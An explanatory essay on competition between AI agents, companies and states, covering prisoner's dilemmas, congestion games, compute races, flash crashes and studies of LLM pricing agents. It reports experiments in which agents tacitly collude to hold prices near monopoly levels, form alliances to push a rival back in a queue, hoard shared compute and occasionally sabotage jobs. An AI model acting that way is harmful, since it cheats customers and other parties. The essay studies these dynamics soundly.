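# Competition between AI systems: individual gains, collective losses and arms races

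## How individual gains can add up to a collective loss

Competition involving AI takes place at three levels. AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human direction, bargain and bid against one another. The companies that build them compete for customers and investors. States compete to have the better AI, above all in their armed forces. At each level, a party can make a move that benefits it as long as the others carry on as before, which is an individual gain. If they all make the move, they may all end up worse off than if they had coordinated, which is a collective loss. This mechanism is much older than AI, and plenty of competition does no such harm.

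### Agents, companies, states

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads market among its staff in which AI agents did all the negotiating. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents of 69 employees struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more on average as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer, while the median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as the others did. The exact figures may not carry over to real commerce, since this was a pilot among colleagues trading small sums, but they illustrate how one agent can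 gain a few dollars per deal at the expense of someone who does not notice.

The sums are larger when companies compete. The Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will take more than $7 trillion over five years. To earn that back, frontier companies have to stay ahead of each other and keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which can be cheaper. Insiders told Mills that this race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Their testimony is good evidence of an incentive to skip safety work, but it doesn't show how much companies have skipped as a result.

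The plainest example among states is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which the US Department of War (2026), better known as the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and told commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend.

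These levels are nested. The same memorandum called for "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic's contracts had two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to drop the company, label it a "supply chain risk" and use the law to force the removal of the safeguards, and that Anthropic would keep them anyway. The Pentagon applied the label in March, and Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting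 of Anthropic* (2026). By then the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Companies in turn shape their agents. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records that The Intercept won through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, which show that the US military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". How often a model declines a request depends largely on how its developer trains it, so a demand that starts with rivalry between states can end up as a trait of an individual agent. The request is not proof of what OpenAI delivered, and Anthropic's case shows that a company can refuse, at some loss to itself. But Amodei also promised a smooth transition to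 another provider. If a rival accepts the wider terms, Anthropic loses a customer and the military's use of AI changes little.

### Externalities and the prisoner's dilemma

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. The AI Impacts wiki page *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives an example from farming. A company that switched to a less dangerous but more expensive pesticide would lose business to a seller who still used the cheaper one, so the harm would continue. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example with AI agents. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This would benefit the user but harm the restaurants and other diners.

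Game theorists study such situations with a two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with caps instead of the usual story about two prisoners. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide, without any binding agreement, whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2, and both caps together at 3. The table lists Bill's payoff first.

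| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is therefore Bill's dominant strategy, the choice that serves him best whatever the other player does. The same is true for Rose. So both keep and get 1 each, though both would have preferred to swap and get 2. Both keeping is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does best by defecting (here, keeping) whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

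The collective loss comes from an externality. A player who gives away a cap loses 1, and the other player gains 2. Bill ignores Rose's gain because he has no reason to count it.

The argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs, so neither better information about the other side nor greater intelligence as such helps. One objection matters more for AI agents than for people. Two agents may run on the same model, and some decision theorists hold that a player facing a near-copy should reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if the player cooperates, the other will too. Hammond and colleagues list this as a direction for research. It would not help Bill and Rose, who are not copies of each other.

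The table also doesn't predict what happens when the same players meet repeatedly. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea of Nash equilibrium. John Nash replied that a game of a hundred rounds is a different game from a single round.

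### Ten actors

The outcome gets worse with more players. Suppose each of ten actors can take an action that gains it 1 but makes the group lose 3, shared equally among all ten. An actor loses 0.3 from its own action, so it nets 0.7. It also loses 0.3 from each other actor's action, but that happens whether or not it acts, so acting always leaves it 0.7 better off. Acting is therefore dominant, and all ten act. Each gains 1 and loses 0.3 from each of the ten actions, ending at −2. If all ten had held back, each would have ended at 0. But an actor that holds back alone ends at −2.7, which is worse than acting with the others.

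An individual benefits from an action when its gain exceeds its share of the harm, but the group loses when the total harm exceeds that gain. If ten actors share the harm equally and the one who acts gains 1, the action benefits that individual but hurts the group whenever the total harm is between 1 and 10. Below 1, the group gains overall, and above 10, nobody acts.

The number of rivals also matters. If only two actors shared the loss of 3, each would lose 1.5 from its own action and gain only 1, so neither would act. With four or more, each loses less than it gains by acting, so they all act. A field can therefore go from restraint to collective loss just because more competitors enter it, even if the technology and everyone's motives stay the same.

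The example is simplified. Real actors are often unsure how much harm their actions do, they respond to each other, and the harm is rarely spread evenly. Whether there is a collective loss also depends on who counts as part of the group. Most of the harm from a dangerous pesticide falls on people outside the industry, so the sellers as a group may still gain and have no wish to stop. Whether the race between AI developers has payoffs like these is a separate and disputed question.

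### Waste, instability and shared hazard

Collective losses come in at least three kinds, and they behave differently.

Waste is a loss in which rivals' efforts cancel out and their positions stay the same. If everyone in Anthropic's market bought the stronger agent, Opus, nobody would have an edge on price and everybody would be paying for the larger model. Opus helps a seller raise the price about as much as it helps a buyer lower it. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The upgrade might not be pure waste, because Opus users also closed about two more deals each, and extra trades can be a real benefit. Some of those deals, though, may have come at the expense of Haiku users in the same market.

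Instability is a loss in which interaction produces large swings, overload, cascades or escalation. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, as trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the day before. Hammond and colleagues use the episode to show how fast automated traders can amplify each other's moves. They add that later studies found that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash, but did not rule out that they contributed to it. Every trader may have made a reasonable choice given the information it had. The trouble came from the speed of trading and from many programs reacting to the same signals at once, and it could recur in a new form if a handful of AI models end up making the decisions for a vast number of agents.

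A stable outcome can be worse for a group than an unstable one. Bill and Rose, each holding on to the wrong cap, are stable because neither will switch, and they can go on forever getting 1 each, which is 1 less than they could have had. A market that pays every trader 2 in nine years out of ten and costs every trader 5 in the tenth is unstable, but it averages 1.3 a year. Swings amount to a collective loss only when the group could have had something better without them, for instance because a bad year bankrupts people who would have recovered. Cycles among learning agents "need not carry any risk" in themselves, as Hammond and colleagues put it, but they can spoil a system that relies on the agents settling down. In a second-price auction, for example, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the goods are worth to you. Yet experiments with automated bidders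 have found that their bids can fail to converge on that value.

A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that falls on all parties, whoever causes it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warned of such a hazard when they wrote that competition could push companies and states to deploy unsafe AI "despite this being in no one's best interest". Suppose that each of the ten actors still gains 1 by acting, but that each action, instead of causing a certain loss, adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which every actor would lose 30. An actor's own action then loses it 0.3 on average, exactly as before, and again all ten act. There is a 90% chance that no disaster happens and each ends up at +1, and a 10% chance that each ends up at −29. The average is still −2, but whereas waste shows up in the accounts every year, this risk usually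 leaves no visible loss, so anyone who urged restraint usually looks foolish.

### When the gains do add up

If the harm to the group is zero, each of the ten actors finishes at +1. Without an externality, individual gains add up to a collective gain, and much competition is close to this. A price cut hurts the rival who has to match it, but the buyer gains what the seller loses, and more people can afford the product. Cheap open-weight models spread the technology to customers who could not pay frontier prices. Competition also corrects errors, since a customer who finds one model unreliable can switch to another supplier, and a company that has bet on the wrong approach falls behind one that has not. Hegseth's memorandum credits "robust competition by small teams" for America's lead in commercial AI. The memorandum treats speed as decisive, so it is hardly a neutral source, but few economists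 would dispute the general point.

Project Deal is also an example of collective gain. People got rid of things they did not want and acquired things they did, and 46% said they would pay for such an agent. Every swap has the same prisoner's dilemma structure as Bill and Rose's, but the dilemma did not wreck the trading because Anthropic had promised that the deals would go through. Nobody could keep their own item and take the other person's as well. Functioning markets generally depend on a similar safeguard, such as contract law, reputation or a platform that holds the money.

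AI may also weaken the trap. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems could monitor agreements or act as mediators. AI Impacts notes that better information about who is ahead can dampen a race, because racing is worthwhile only while the result is in some doubt. The organization knows of no case in which such dynamics have led to an outcome bad enough to threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reply to anyone who argues directly from the ten actors to catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence against a shared hazard, because even a real hazard would cause no disaster most of the time.

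Liability is the textbook remedy for an externality, and Mills reports that those who expect a safe future for AI, including President Trump, point to it. In the ten-actor example, if each actor must pay for the full 3 in harm that its action causes, acting brings it −2, so nobody acts. Liability works less well in the disaster version, because the damages come to 300 and an actor that stood to gain 1 will not have the money. Liability also requires a harm that a court can trace to whoever caused it. AI Impacts raises the possibility that companies will use AI to find pesticides that work better and whose damage is harder to trace to them.

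## AI agents competing for a limited resource

Agents that share a limited resource often have no choice that is best whatever the others do, unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma. In the congestion problem, N agents decide at the same time, without communicating, whether to use something that can serve only C of them, such as a row of charging points or a wireless channel. If C or fewer try, all of them get what they wanted. If more than C try, the system overloads and everyone who tried loses out. An agent therefore benefits from trying only if fewer than C others try, and it has to guess what they will do while they are guessing too.

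The economist W. Brian Arthur gave this problem its best-known form in 1994, using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. A hundred people would each like to spend the evening there, but only if fewer than 60 come. Any forecast they all share turns out wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Mori and Johnson (2026) recount in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that even simple players can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies are different enough.

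N agents can share a resource that has room for C of them by each trying to use it with probability C/N, so that on average C of them try. With three agents and one place, each tries a third of the time, and two or more collide in 26% of rounds. But self-interested agents won't keep to that rate under the scoring that Mori and Johnson use, which gives an agent +1 for trying when there is room or for holding back during an overload, and −1 otherwise. If the other two each try a third of the time, an agent that tries scores +1 when neither of them does, which is 4/9 of the time. An agent that holds back scores +1 only when both of them try, which is 1/9 of the time. Each agent therefore gains by trying more often, until all three try half the time and the system overloads in 50% of rounds. Their average score rises slightly, but the people who need the resource to keep working are worse off.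 If holding back scored 0, the agents would settle on trying 29% of the time and overloads would fall to 21% of rounds, so the overload rate depends a good deal on the scoring an experiment uses.

### Johnson's seven agents

In March 2026 the physicist Neil Johnson published *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, an experiment on this problem with language models small enough to run inside a phone or a car. He used seven agents built on old open models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) with 124 to 410 million parameters, and varied the capacity C from 1 to 6.

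In each round, an agent's model receives a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", which are the numbers of agents that tried in recent rounds. The model assigns a probability to each possible next digit. Outside code, which knows C, adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum, f, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it tries with probability

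p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

If f is 0.1, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and tries 10% of the time. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries 90% of the time, and one with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the forecast is. The code then uses the agent's probability to decide at random whether it tries, and scores the result by the ±1 rule.

Johnson compared five populations, which he ranks by sophistication.

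| Level | Population | Overload rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent agents that each try with probability C/N | Calculated |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions adapt to their scores | Calculated |
| 3 | Different models that all follow their forecasts | Simulated |
| 4 | Different models with adapting dispositions | Simulated |
| 5 | The same as level 4, plus grouping with agents of similar disposition | Simulated |

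Johnson ran each simulation for 500 rounds, discarded the first 50, and repeated it with 20 random seeds. When the resource was scarce, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. Once C reached 4, levels 4 and 5 did best, with overload close to zero when capacity was plentiful. The curves cross near C/N = 0.5, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

In the scarcest case, C = 1, the system at level 5 overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson presents this as individuals benefiting while the group fails. But under the scoring rule, agents that try for the resource can win only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so these agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by holding back. Presumably their models forecast a crowd and they stayed out, while the agents with the opposite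 disposition tried for the resource. Staying out saves battery, but in one of Johnson's examples, infusion pumps on a hospital ward share a wireless channel, and a pump that hardly ever transmits gains nothing that matters to the patient.

### Correlated demand

Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the groups that move together. At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, plus a loner. If the capacity C is at least 4, either group fits within it even when the loner joins. If C is 1 or 2, either group can overload the system by itself.

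When the members of a group always act alike, the group's contribution to the variance of total demand grows with the square of its size. If the groups act independently of each other and each agent tries for the resource with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q) times the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 7 for seven independent agents (7 × 1²), 19 for two groups of three and a single agent (3² + 3² + 1²), and 49 for one group of seven (7²). If groups do the opposite of each other, their changes in demand partly cancel out and the total varies less.

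Grouping can help under scarcity because it splits up agents that could otherwise have formed one large herd. With 15 agents, adding the grouping step cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when C/N was 0.40 but raised it by 8.9 points when C/N was 0.67.

Agents need not move in lockstep for the effect to appear. Mori and Johnson give the general formula. If any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of demand is

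N × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

With seven agents, a correlation of only 0.2 more than doubles the variance.

But larger swings do not necessarily make overloads more frequent. Suppose seven agents compete for two places, and each tries with probability 2/7. In one population the agents choose independently, and in the other they all follow a single random draw.

| | Independent agents | One herd |
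|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an overload | 32% | 29% |
| Average demand in those rounds | 3.4 | 7 |
| Rounds in which nobody tries | 9% | 71% |

The herd overloads slightly less often, but when it does, demand is 7 against a capacity of 2, and its excess demand, averaged over all rounds, is about three times as large. It also leaves both places empty most of the time. Frequency matters most for a channel that drops every message as soon as it is over capacity. A power grid needs a separate measure of severity, because a small excess may be tolerable while a large one causes a blackout. Johnson's main comparison counts overloads, so it could rank a population that fails rarely but badly above one that has frequent small overloads.

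### Whether intelligence makes things worse

Johnson's title makes a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The level 1 agents try with probability C/N, which matches average demand to capacity, but Johnson's premise is that devices know neither C nor N. The simplest population therefore has information that the sophisticated ones lack. That information helps a lot at C = 1, where independent agents that try a seventh of the time overload the resource in only 26% of rounds. Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations run "identical cheap firmware". That would work only if somebody wrote 2/7 into the firmware and updated it whenever the number of cars or stations changed.

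When the resource is abundant, the sophisticated populations overload it less often partly because they leave some of it unused. At level 5, demand stays at around three or four agents even when there is room for more, so with six places, at least two usually sit idle. Level 1 populations try to fill all six and overload the resource in 34% of rounds.

The ladder doesn't vary intelligence in the ordinary sense either. Its higher levels add diversity, adaptation and grouping, while the models stay tiny. Outside code forms the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether devices would form them by themselves.

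For evidence about larger models, Johnson cites the joint experiment with Dhwanil Mori that appeared a month earlier. Mori and Johnson told groups of three or four agents the values of N and C and had them play for 30 to 100 rounds. With four agents and two places, large commercial models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

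Both groups of models did badly, but the gap between them is weak evidence about intelligence. The 43 runs differed in several ways, and Mori and Johnson warn that this may have distorted the comparison. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds had an overload, the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a cluster whose average is 21%.

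The instructions affected overload more than the size of the model did. With three large-model agents and one place, overload ranged from 25% when the prompts described all three as cautious to 89% when they described them as optimists. The optimists overloaded the system because each of them tried for the place about nine times out of ten, not because of correlation between their choices, which was close to zero.

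*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) came closer to a fair test by mixing two models from one family. Eleven agents played the minority game for 100 rounds, some on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scoring +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. The average score is always negative because most players end up on the crowded side. A lone Pro agent beat the Flash-Lite agents by 0.11 per round. With two or three Pro agents, this advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 per round less than the Flash-Lite agents. When all eleven ran Pro, each lost 0.40 per round, compared with 0.26 for eleven Flash-Lite agents and about 0.25 for players who flip coins.

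A short calculation shows why the edge disappears so early. On a scale from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for complete predictability, a Flash-Lite agent leaned towards one side by about 0.08, given the recent results, and a Pro agent by about 0.47. If the Pro agents lean against the crowd, the side they favour tends to become the majority side once their share of the population, s, is large enough that 0.47 × s exceeds 0.08 × (1 − s). This happens at about 14%, or between one and two agents out of eleven.

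Better reasoning can help an agent when no other agent has it, but hurt when many agents reason the same way. Chong and colleagues attribute the loss to sharing one model rather than to that model's strength. This seems right, but they have not tested six agents that share a model of middling ability. They also ran each mix only one to three times, so the lone agent's advantage could be noise. The benchmark study *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found no link between model size and success when copies of one model had to coordinate without communicating. Copies often did well when they had to make matching choices, which could also help them keep prices high as sellers. Copies of several open-weight models did badly when they had to make different choices.

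Making agents behave less alike is hard. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number that it could have used to randomize its choice, but few choices followed the number, and the Pro agents did not regain their advantage. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small model played the El Farol game, and the group tended to do worse when agents could see more of each other's past moves. A more dependable fix is to have the model set a probability and ordinary code make the random choice, which is close to what Mori and Johnson recommend.

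### Compute and energy

Some contests over resources are prisoner's dilemmas. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up a "race for compute" among five agents that shared a server with a capacity of 20 units per round. Each agent could request 2 to 8 units. If the requests totalled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20 / total)², so the more the agents requested beyond that limit, the less they received in total.

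If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4. If one of them then asks for 8, it gets 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8 each. Within the permitted range, an agent gets more compute by asking for more, whatever the others ask for. Agents that care only about their own share will therefore all ask for 8, and each will get 2.

Huang and colleagues told their agents to produce good work and avoid triggering the penalty, and varied which goal, if either, came first. Losses were lower when the prompt put the shared limit first or gave the goals no order than when it put the agent's own work first. But none of the three prompts eliminated the overload, even though the agents saw a report on the cuts after every round. Some kept their requests high and counted on others to cut back. The trial was small, with five rounds and three repetitions, but the result is what one would expect from the payoffs. A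 fixed quota for each agent would remove the temptation to request too much.

The same researchers also saw alliances form without grouping code like Johnson's. Agents A, B and C queued for one processor with 20 cheap hours, but their jobs needed 30 hours in total. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials A used this power, always in favour of C, and one log recorded the reason as "Creating an ally". B was already next in line, so only a favour to C changed the order, and it pushed B back. When the favour cost nothing, A and C tended to finish their jobs while B could not. A fee of $80 made this less common. The queue's rules were a large part of the cause, because they let agents push a rival back for free.

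Greater scarcity does not always cause more agents to fail. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents running on small open models spend energy on every word they generate, and larger models use more per word. They regain energy through jobs, which involve answering exam questions, and shut down if they run out. In the competitive version, each agent's goal is to maximise its own energy. When Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6, the three smallest models still survived all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger models ran out of energy in every run, as they had with 12 jobs. When all models used the same amount of energy per word, none ran out, which suggests that the larger models failed because of their higher energy use rather than because of competition.

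The agents also rarely sabotaged each other. An agent could spend 10 units of energy to stop a job from rewarding anyone, but only one agent did this, four times in total.

These results are reassuring only up to a point. Six jobs for five agents still left enough for everyone. Two agents that solved the same job split the reward, which is much milder than an overload in which everybody who tried gets nothing. The goal was to have a lot of energy, not more than the others, so sabotage didn't directly benefit the agent that used it, and a contest for rank would test restraint better. Still, the simulation shows that talking helps. Before each decision, the agents could recommend actions to one another. When Hansen and colleagues removed this step from the competitive version, the number of times agents chose the same job rose from about 13 to 21 per run.

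### The flash crash

In all these games the agents choose at the same time, but in a market one program's trade becomes the next program's input within a fraction of a second, so a small imbalance can grow into a cascade. The standard example is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010.

In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described the loop. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, but their net purchases came to only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. An automatic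 five-second pause on the futures exchange interrupted the loop, and prices soon began to recover. How much this one sale was to blame is still disputed, but whatever its share, no trader could have imposed the pause on the others.

Traders built on language models could behave better or worse than the fixed-rule programs of 2010. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which such agents replaced conventional trading algorithms. The agents could make the market more stable, but this benefit disappeared when they all used the same information. If that information was misleading, the market could become less stable than one made up of traders acting at random. The agents' choices also became more alike as the models became more capable, so improving the models could make the market riskier.

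Having more traders would not necessarily reduce this risk. If 1,000 independent agents each sell half the time, the share selling at any moment is typically within 2 percentage points of 50%. When all 11 agents in Chong and colleagues' experiment ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between their choices was 0.16. If the same correlation held among 1,000 traders, the share selling would typically differ from 50% by 20 points, and by almost the same amount with a million traders. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, reaches the same conclusion from a more general model and argues for limiting how far the financial system depends on any single AI model. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how strongly the trading agents now in use are correlated.

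## Price competition and collusion between AI agents

AI agents that make similar decisions lose out when they crowd the same charging point or market, but sellers that make similar decisions may gain at their customers' expense if they all settle on the same high price. Collusion means that rivals keep prices above the competitive level through mutual restraint, with or without an agreement. Agents can collude without exchanging messages.

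### When undercutting does not pay

Much of the research uses the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost $1 to supply. In every round both set a price, and 100 potential customers buy from one seller, from the other or not at all. If each seller chooses the price that earns it the most given the other's price, both end up at $1.47. This is the competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. (It is above cost because the products differ a little and some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer.) A single owner of both sellers would charge $1.92, the monopoly price. The market's demand formula gives these profits:

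| Situation | The seller's price | Its profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.92 | $33.8 |
| It undercuts a rival that stays at $1.92 | $1.66 | $41.2 |
| Its rival undercuts it | $1.92 | $20.0 |
| Both charge the competitive price | $1.47 | $22.3 |

A seller that undercuts its rival gains $7.4 in the first round. If the rival responds by permanently dropping its price to $1.47, the seller loses $11.5 in every later round, so one round of retaliation more than cancels the gain. The threat of retaliation is credible because once both sellers charge $1.47, neither gains by raising its price alone.

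The threat works only if the seller cares enough about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar earned one round from now. In today's money, the price war costs the seller $11.5 × δ / (1 − δ), which exceeds the $7.4 gain from undercutting when δ is above 0.39. At δ = 0.95, the price war costs about $218. At δ = 0, the seller cares only about the current round and always undercuts.

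The rival also has to notice the cut. If it notices with probability ρ, the seller holds its price only if δ is at least 7.4 / (7.4 + 11.5ρ). That threshold rises from 0.39 when the rival notices every cut to 0.87 when it notices one in ten.

### From trial and error to language models

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple software can learn to keep prices high in this market. Their sellers used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much each price will earn in the long run, given the prices in the last round. Without being told to collude, the sellers learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several rounds.

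Few businesses would want such a seller, since it needs a long and costly training period and rivals can easily exploit it. A language model comes already trained, so in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Neither agent knew the demand formula or that its rival was a computer, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

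Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability", while the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Agents with the second prompt charged $1.69 on average and earned $28.6 per round, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Those with the first prompt charged more, sometimes over $1.92, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, they consistently answered that a lower price sells more, so they did not lack the information in the second prompt. A small change in emphasis was enough to change the prices agents charged.

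In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.2, so a model two years newer still priced well above the competitive level.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an early round, replacing an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. Over 3,024 such trials, the agent's next price averaged 4 cents higher than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 4 cents, so the sentence's content had an effect beyond that of erasing the notes. Worry about price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, but probably only one of several. The 4-cent effect is small compared with the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price, which was 22 cents even for the lower-priced agents,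 and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

The agents' actual punishments were also mild. With the first prompt, an agent responded to a 10-cent cut by its rival with a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. If that rate held for large cuts too, a seller that went from $1.92 to $1.66 and stayed there would eventually bring its rival's price down by only about 5 cents, and would still earn about $39 per round, more than it got by holding its price. A deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the average one, but in a further test that paired an agent using the first prompt with one using the second, the second agent charged less and earned more. These agents seem to avoid cutting prices more out of caution than because their rivals' retaliation would make a cut unprofitable.

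### Sellers that differ

Two copies of one model with the same goal and the same data are an easy case for collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that differed from each other. They used a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. The prompt for "patient" agents gave a discount factor of δ = 0.95.

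| Pair of sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one with δ = 0 | $1.62 | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion one | $1.78 | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |

The data result fits the theory closely. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60, and the better-informed one settled at $1.55 because it had learned that its rival would not respond if it undercut. The patience result fits less well. In theory, one seller with δ = 0 should bring both sellers' prices down to $1.47, because threats about the future don't deter it, yet prices stayed 10% higher. A milder instruction about the future may have no effect. When Fish and colleagues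 told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at $1.69.

A difference in model size did not help customers either. The larger model set a high, steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle as two equal models. When a language model competed with Q-learning sellers, prices never settled because the Q-learning sellers kept changing theirs in ways the language model could not stabilize.

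More sellers should make collusion harder, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting. Keppo and colleagues tested this with up to five patient agents and concluded that it is true. But they compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, and the same demand formula can be used to calculate by how much.

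| Sellers | Average price | Rise as reported | Competitive price for that number | Rise over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three agents did better than two, and their price of $2.00 was exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge. Five agents never settled on a common price, but customers still paid about 15% too much. They may have paid more, because that figure is based on the lowest price any of the five charged in the final round. So extra competitors weaken collusion, starting with the fourth, but five agents were not enough to end it.

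How fragile the collusion is also depends on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each pairing five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. As before, differences in patience and data lowered prices, cutting this markup to 36% and 42% respectively. But even these reduced prices, $2.00 and $2.09, were above the monopoly price of $1.92. The researchers did not test GPT-5-mini with three or more sellers.

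### One model behind many shops

These differences protect customers only while they last. If most shops get their pricing agents from the same few AI companies, the agents may share a model, a standard prompt and a feed of market data. Each shop would still decide for itself, but the decisions would tend to match, as they often did between copies of one model in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* Fish and colleagues point out that rival sellers could even have identical instructions if they download the same ready-made pricing assistant.

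Some field evidence for this predates language models. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted it, a result that Keppo and colleagues cite in favour of diversity. But the study doesn't show that the stations used the same program. A shared model is also not sufficient for a stable high price, since the five experimental agents that failed to agree on a price were all copies of one model with the same prompt.

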